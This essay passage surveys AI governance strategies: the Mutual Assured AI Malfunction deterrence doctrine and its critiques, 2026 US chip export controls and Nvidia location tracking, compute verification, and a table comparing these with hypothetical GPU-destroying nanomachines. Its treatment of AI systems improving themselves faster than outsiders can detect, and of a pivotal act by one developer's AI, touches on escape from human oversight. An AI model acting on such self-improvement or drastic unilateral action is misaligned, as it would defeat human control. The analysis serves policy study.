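*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) assumes that states will act out of fear. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that a country with the only superintelligence could dominate the others, perhaps by finding a way around their nuclear weapons, so rivals would sabotage any attempt to build one before it succeeded. If every country expected this, none would openly try to build superintelligence.

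They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage would come before the rival had its weapon, whereas the nuclear doctrine relies on retaliation. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a survey of possible strategies, suggests that something like MAIM may arise by default.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the clearest example of what should trigger sabotage, which is many AI systems designing their successors without human researchers. They want states to discuss their limits openly, respond to violations in gradual steps and accept some inspection. They argue that the threat is credible because the leading data centres are too big and give off too much heat to be moved underground easily.

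Critics doubt that states could see enough of a rival's AI work to know when to act. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service. The United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. It might also miss a better algorithm while watching the chips. DeepSeek-R1 surprised senior American officials because it needed much less computing infrastructure than comparable American models. A government that feared missing the next breakthrough would be tempted to attack early, and its rival, knowing this, would be tempted to attack first.

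Hendrycks and Khoja reply that any race to superintelligence would create these dangers, with or without their plan. That is true, but the plan is meant to reduce them, which it can do only if governments get reliable warning. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* points out that the plan assumes AI passes through a stage that outsiders can detect and interrupt in time. David Abecassis, who also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, thinks AI systems that improve themselves might pass through that stage in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja expect it to take months or years. Nobody has observed the process, so governments would have to choose their tripwires without knowing who is right.

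Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. A country loses its AI project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a country that tries would also spend heavily on defences and reveal its hostile intentions. They add that MAIM can be useful even if it does not prevent superintelligence, because it slows attempts and makes each side's intentions clearer. This may be a good argument for using MAIM to manage a crisis, but MAIM is a poor substitute for stopping AI development, because states could keep training more powerful models as long as they stayed below whatever level provoked their rivals.

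### Export controls and location checks in late 2026

Export controls are already in force, but they mainly affect which countries get the chips. A GPU that an American company cannot sell to China may go to a data centre in Texas instead.

The controls also change with politics. Mondaq's *Administration Policies On Advanced AI Chips Codified, With Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) reports that in January the US government began to judge applications to sell Nvidia's H200 and weaker chips to China case by case, instead of refusing them by default. By December, Congress was moving the other way. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some of the company's chips had been diverted to China. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted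 chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes four bills that had not become law by early December. The Chip Security Act would require chipmakers to track where their advanced chips are. The Remote Access Security Act would let officials regulate Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries. The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more control over export decisions, and the Match Act would press allies to stop selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China and servicing it there. Several lawmakers hoped to attach these measures to the annual defence bill.

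Before Congress acted, Nvidia said on 30 November that it would require some AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of their chips. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* says the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs. That is about 1 percent of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025.

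Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that smugglers could fake or disable location signals while honest companies bore the cost. A correct location can also mislead, since a GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company or training a model for a middleman with ties to China. The Atlantic Council supports the Chip Security Act but agrees that location alone doesn't show how someone is using a chip. It argues that automatic checks would still help because there is so little enforcement now. In 2025, the United States had one export-control officer for all of Southeast Asia.

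A halt to AI development would need checks on what AI chips are used for as well as where they are. Scher and colleagues want the chips to have tamper-resistant devices that could distinguish training a new model from running an existing one. Until someone develops these devices, inspectors would need regular physical access to the hardware.

Export controls could make a later treaty harder to enforce. Huang argues that keeping Nvidia out of China lets Huawei grow in a protected home market. If China builds a complete chip industry, the coalition will have more factories to monitor and fewer foreign suppliers it can use to put pressure on China.

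### How the options compare

| Option | What it requires | What it would stop | How long it could last | State in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's agreement | Consent of the United States and China, and pressure on other countries | Nearly all large training runs, but not the use of existing models | Decades, if the main members stay | A draft; inspectors could start with existing methods |
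| Threats of sabotage | States that can observe and disrupt rival projects | Projects that seem close to superintelligence | As long as rivals believe the threats | States have the means but no agreed limits |
| Export controls | Cooperation from the countries that supply chips and equipment | Some countries' access to chips | Until policy changes or those countries make their own | In force, with large-scale smuggling |
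| Location checks | Cooperation from chipmakers and owners | Nothing directly; they help to enforce other rules | Until owners learn to evade them | More than 100,000 Nvidia GPUs |
| Nanomachines that destroy GPUs | An AI able to design them and an owner willing to release them | Nearly all large-scale AI computing | Indefinitely, if they also prevented rebuilding | Do not exist |

The first four options use technology that exists or is already being developed, but they depend on states agreeing to rules or forcing rules on one another. Nanomachines would not, which explains their place in the argument about pivotal acts. That argument concerns what one AI developer could do alone, and a developer cannot sign a treaty, impose export controls or threaten China with an army.

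An AI too weak to build nanomachines might still help engineers design tamper-resistant checks for chips, or help inspectors work out what a data centre is doing. That could supply the verification technology that the Harrises say an emergency deal would lack. Yudkowsky could fairly object that this would not be a pivotal act, since governments would still have to choose to halt AI computing.
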